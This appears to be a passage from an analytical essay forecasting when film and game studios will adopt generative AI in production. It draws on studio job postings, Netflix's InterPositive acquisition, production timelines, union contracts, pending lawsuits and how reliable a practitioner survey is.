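The best recent evidence of what studios are planning comes from their job advertisements. The Los Angeles Times found that Disney, Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros., Sony, Netflix and Amazon MGM had about 250 open jobs in late June 2026, and that about 30 of them, or 12 percent, were likely connected to AI. The newspaper collected the postings with a program it built using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the investigation was published on 26 July 2026 under the headline *Hollywood's AI hiring is real*. Other sites carry it as *Hollywood fights AI in public while quietly building it into movies*.

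Not all of those people would make films. Slashdot's *Hollywood Fights AI In Public While Quietly Building It Into Movies*, which reproduces long extracts, reports that three of the Disney jobs were in "content security", which includes assessing AI tools and preventing piracy. At Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros. and Sony, the advertisements pointed to marketing, distribution and audience analysis. Only Disney, Netflix and Amazon advertised for creative AI work, and they seem to be building repeatable methods for visual effects, animation, sound and dubbing.

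Two of the companies hiring for production also appear in Animum's sample. ILM, which Disney owns, wanted supervisors to explore AI and other new technology and develop production workflows from it. Netflix advertised for a "Manager, Generative Workflows" to bring AI into its films for the United States and Canada. TechFeed says this post did not exist a year earlier. According to the advertisement, the industry had plenty of plans for generative AI but had tested few of them in real production. An employee of either company could truthfully have told Animum "not yet" and still expected the company to be using AI in production by 2031.

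Job vacancies exaggerate how common AI work is today, since they show where a company is growing rather than what most of its staff do. They are a better guide to a company's plans than a press release, because the company intends to pay the salaries. The count also misses nearly all independent VFX vendors, and it can't show whether a studio filled the jobs or used what the new hires built.

The newspaper also reported on AI use that studios don't admit. Some people in Hollywood compared it to cosmetic surgery, which everyone knows about but few admit to. Yoland Yan, a co-founder of the company behind ComfyUI, said that plenty of studios hire for AI but "never talk about it in public". (Semafor omits "plenty of", which makes it sound as if every studio keeps quiet.) Yan has a commercial interest in studios using AI, but also knows which ones are buying the company's product. According to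 the article, studios keep quiet partly because they fear a backlash from consumers and unions.

Studios report on their use of AI to the unions at confidential meetings twice a year. According to TechFeed, they say they have not yet used AI to replace a person completely. The actors' union has no evidence that generative AI is creating performances, and none of the advertised jobs involved building AI actors or AI that writes scripts. The undisclosed use is therefore more likely to be in effects, sound and planning than in acting or writing, though studios probably wouldn't reveal their most controversial projects in job advertisements.

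### Partnerships and purchases

*A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA four days before the Los Angeles Times article, described studios as using AI "more and more openly". Both accounts can be right, because companies announce deals with AI firms and a few now name individual scenes that used AI, but none publishes a list of generated shots. At a festival run by the AI company Runway, Netflix's Girish Balakrishnan said that AI had generated crowds of football fans for *Brazil '70* and establishing shots for *Glory*.

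Netflix has made the largest purchase, reportedly buying Ben Affleck's company, InterPositive, for between $500 million and $600 million. massiveflux's *Hollywood Gets AI-curious* cites NPR's description of the software, which lets filmmakers build a model from scenes they have already shot and use it for laborious details. Affleck has mentioned fixing the lighting and generating missing shots. If Netflix used the software on 300 titles a year for five years, it would have to save about $330,000 to $400,000 per title to recover the price, ignoring running costs. That would be a small sum on a big-budget film, so Netflix has a strong reason to use the tool in as many productions as it can.

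Amazon advertised for a senior executive to lead the adoption of AI tools across production, and TechFeed reports that in May it ordered three animated series through its fund for AI creators. The Peak reports that A24, an independent studio known for films by distinctive directors, signed an AI partnership with Google in June. These moves are stronger evidence that the companies intend to use AI than that it has produced results. Slashdot's *Hollywood Already Uses Generative AI (And Is Hiding It)* summarises a 2025 New York Magazine article, according to which Lionsgate's partnership with Runway might cut the cost of some productions from $100 million to $50 million. The closest documented case is still 17 minutes of a Netflix documentary series, which Netflix says it made at half the cost.

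Some of the activity counted as AI adoption has little to do with making films. Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026) puts Netflix's purchase next to an AI avatar of the television host Andy Cohen, which helps people use the streaming service Peacock and could succeed without changing how anything is produced.

### A film and a game approved in January 2027

Long schedules are the most predictable cause of delay. The table shows plausible timetables for an effects-heavy film and a big-budget game. Real timetables vary widely, and Larian took about six years to make *Baldur's Gate 3*.

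| Year | Film | Game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | Script, design and bids from VFX vendors; the contracts set the rules on AI by autumn | Prototype and choice of game engine |
| 2028 | Filming in spring; most VFX work starts in summer | The team settles its file formats and main tools by the end of the year |
| 2029 | VFX until summer; release in autumn | Full production |
| 2030 | A sequel could be filming | Full production |
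| 2031 | The sequel comes out | Testing and corrections |
| 2032 | | Release in spring, then updates |

The film's makers have to choose some tools by late 2027 or early 2028, mainly those that affect files passed between departments, such as the characters' digital skeletons. They can choose a tool for a single shot much later. If a better model appears in early 2029, a compositor could still use it on a stormy sky, but only if the contract signed in 2027 allows it, and that contract may become outdated sooner than the software.

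The game's programmers can switch coding assistants at any time, but after 2028 its artists can't easily change how they make 3D models, because new models have to work alongside thousands of existing ones. The studio also faces legal risk for longer, because a texture generated in 2029 goes on sale in 2032, under whatever copyright rulings and store rules apply by then.

A film studio that refuses AI in 2027 can still use it on the sequel and release that film in 2031. A game studio that refuses in 2028 probably has to wait for its next game, so games have lower odds in the table of readings. That next game would still count towards Animum's forecast if its makers used AI on it in 2031, because the forecast is about production, not release.

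Labour terms are less of an obstacle to AI than they were in 2023. They regulate AI, but a studio can meet them and still use it. The actors ratified a new four-year contract in June 2026, so the 2027 film could come out before the next negotiation, but the sequel might be in production during it. The A.V. Club's *AI has already proven it won't save the movies* reports that the directors' 2026 contract requires companies to give directors advance notice of any requirement to use AI. Quartz reports that the writers dropped their demand for payment for AI training and concentrated on their health fund.

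It is harder to predict how long filmmakers and audiences will resist AI. The A.V. Club sees no indication that AI is saving Hollywood and notes that the public attention AI gets is usually negative. The Economist's *Hollywood is entering its AI era* quotes Kane Parsons, director of the hit film *Backrooms*, who would make AI "disappear" if he could. A director with a hit can keep AI out of a film that the studio badly wants. Crews have less power than such a director and more reason to fear AI. Duke University reports that production jobs fell by over 35 percent between October 2022 and February 2026. AI probably didn't cause most of that fall, because the tools were too weak for much of the period, but people who have lost work are unlikely to welcome software meant to make crews smaller.

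Unsettled lawsuits add to the delay because the producer of the 2027 film may have to sign its warranties before the main cases over pictures and video reach a final appeal.

### How much such forecasts are worth

Animum's respondents know how a shot gets made and why a supervisor sends it back, which most forecasters of AI don't. But their careers are at stake, which could bias their answers either way. An artist who has spent a year learning ComfyUI would like studios to want it, while one who fears losing their job may hopefully call AI unlikely or gloomily call it inevitable. Respondents also read the same trade news and talk to each other, so agreement among 85 of them is much weaker evidence than 85 independent judgements would be.

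Recent experience supports forecasts of fast progress. Models solved under 2 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, when it appeared in November 2024, and their scores rose rapidly during 2025.

However, solving a mathematics problem doesn't require an insurer's approval or output that a lighting department can use, as film production can. The fast-growing revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to a measure of adoption. Customers are buying AI, but film studios are a small and unusually cautious part of that market.

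Executives' early promises about automatic rotoscoping in VFX did not hold up well. The models of 2031 will probably be better than most respondents expect, though production pipelines will probably change more slowly than the models.

Bolder forecasts will be easier to check. According to Фильм Про's *ИИ в игровом кино* (2026), Konstantin Ernst said that good feature films made entirely by AI, without live actors, were one or two years away. Ernst runs Russia's Channel One, which is planning its own AI programmes. The AI-made film *Gods Don't Give Gifts* has since reached cinemas, though it uses human voices, and people can always disagree about whether such a film is good. Even if Ernst is right, one good film would not make the method standard at studios spending $200 million on a production.

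### Which obstacle will give way first?

Few people in this debate say which of the two main obstacles will be overcome first, but the arguments of those who expect rapid adoption mostly imply that it will be control. Bryn Mooser, who runs an AI film studio, told the Los Angeles Times that more productions were adopting AI than ever, although it remained hard to adopt socially, ethically and legally. He did not include technical problems among those difficulties. Models also improve faster than courts rule. ByteDance went from Seedance 1 to Seedance 2.5 while the Hollywood studios' case against Midjourney had still not reached trial.

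Of the obstacles that could delay adoption, the legal ones seem likely to ease first, at least in practice. A studio doesn't have to wait for a court ruling if it can license a model, train one on its own footage or limit AI to material it doesn't need to own. Keeping a coat the same across forty shots is a technical problem that no contract can solve. Powershifter, which analysed job listings for AI film work, found that the share asking for consistent characters and visuals rose from 21 percent in 2025 to 35 percent in 2026. Employers may be attempting longer and more ambitious work, but they evidently still need people to solve the problem.

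The order probably depends on the shot. In a distant crowd or a stormy sky, small inconsistencies are hard to see and ownership matters little, so a studio can go ahead as soon as its insurer and distributor agree. For a lead character, better control could both reduce inconsistencies and strengthen the studio's claim to own the result. But the Copyright Office would have to accept that claim, and a studio approving a film in 2027 can't count on that.
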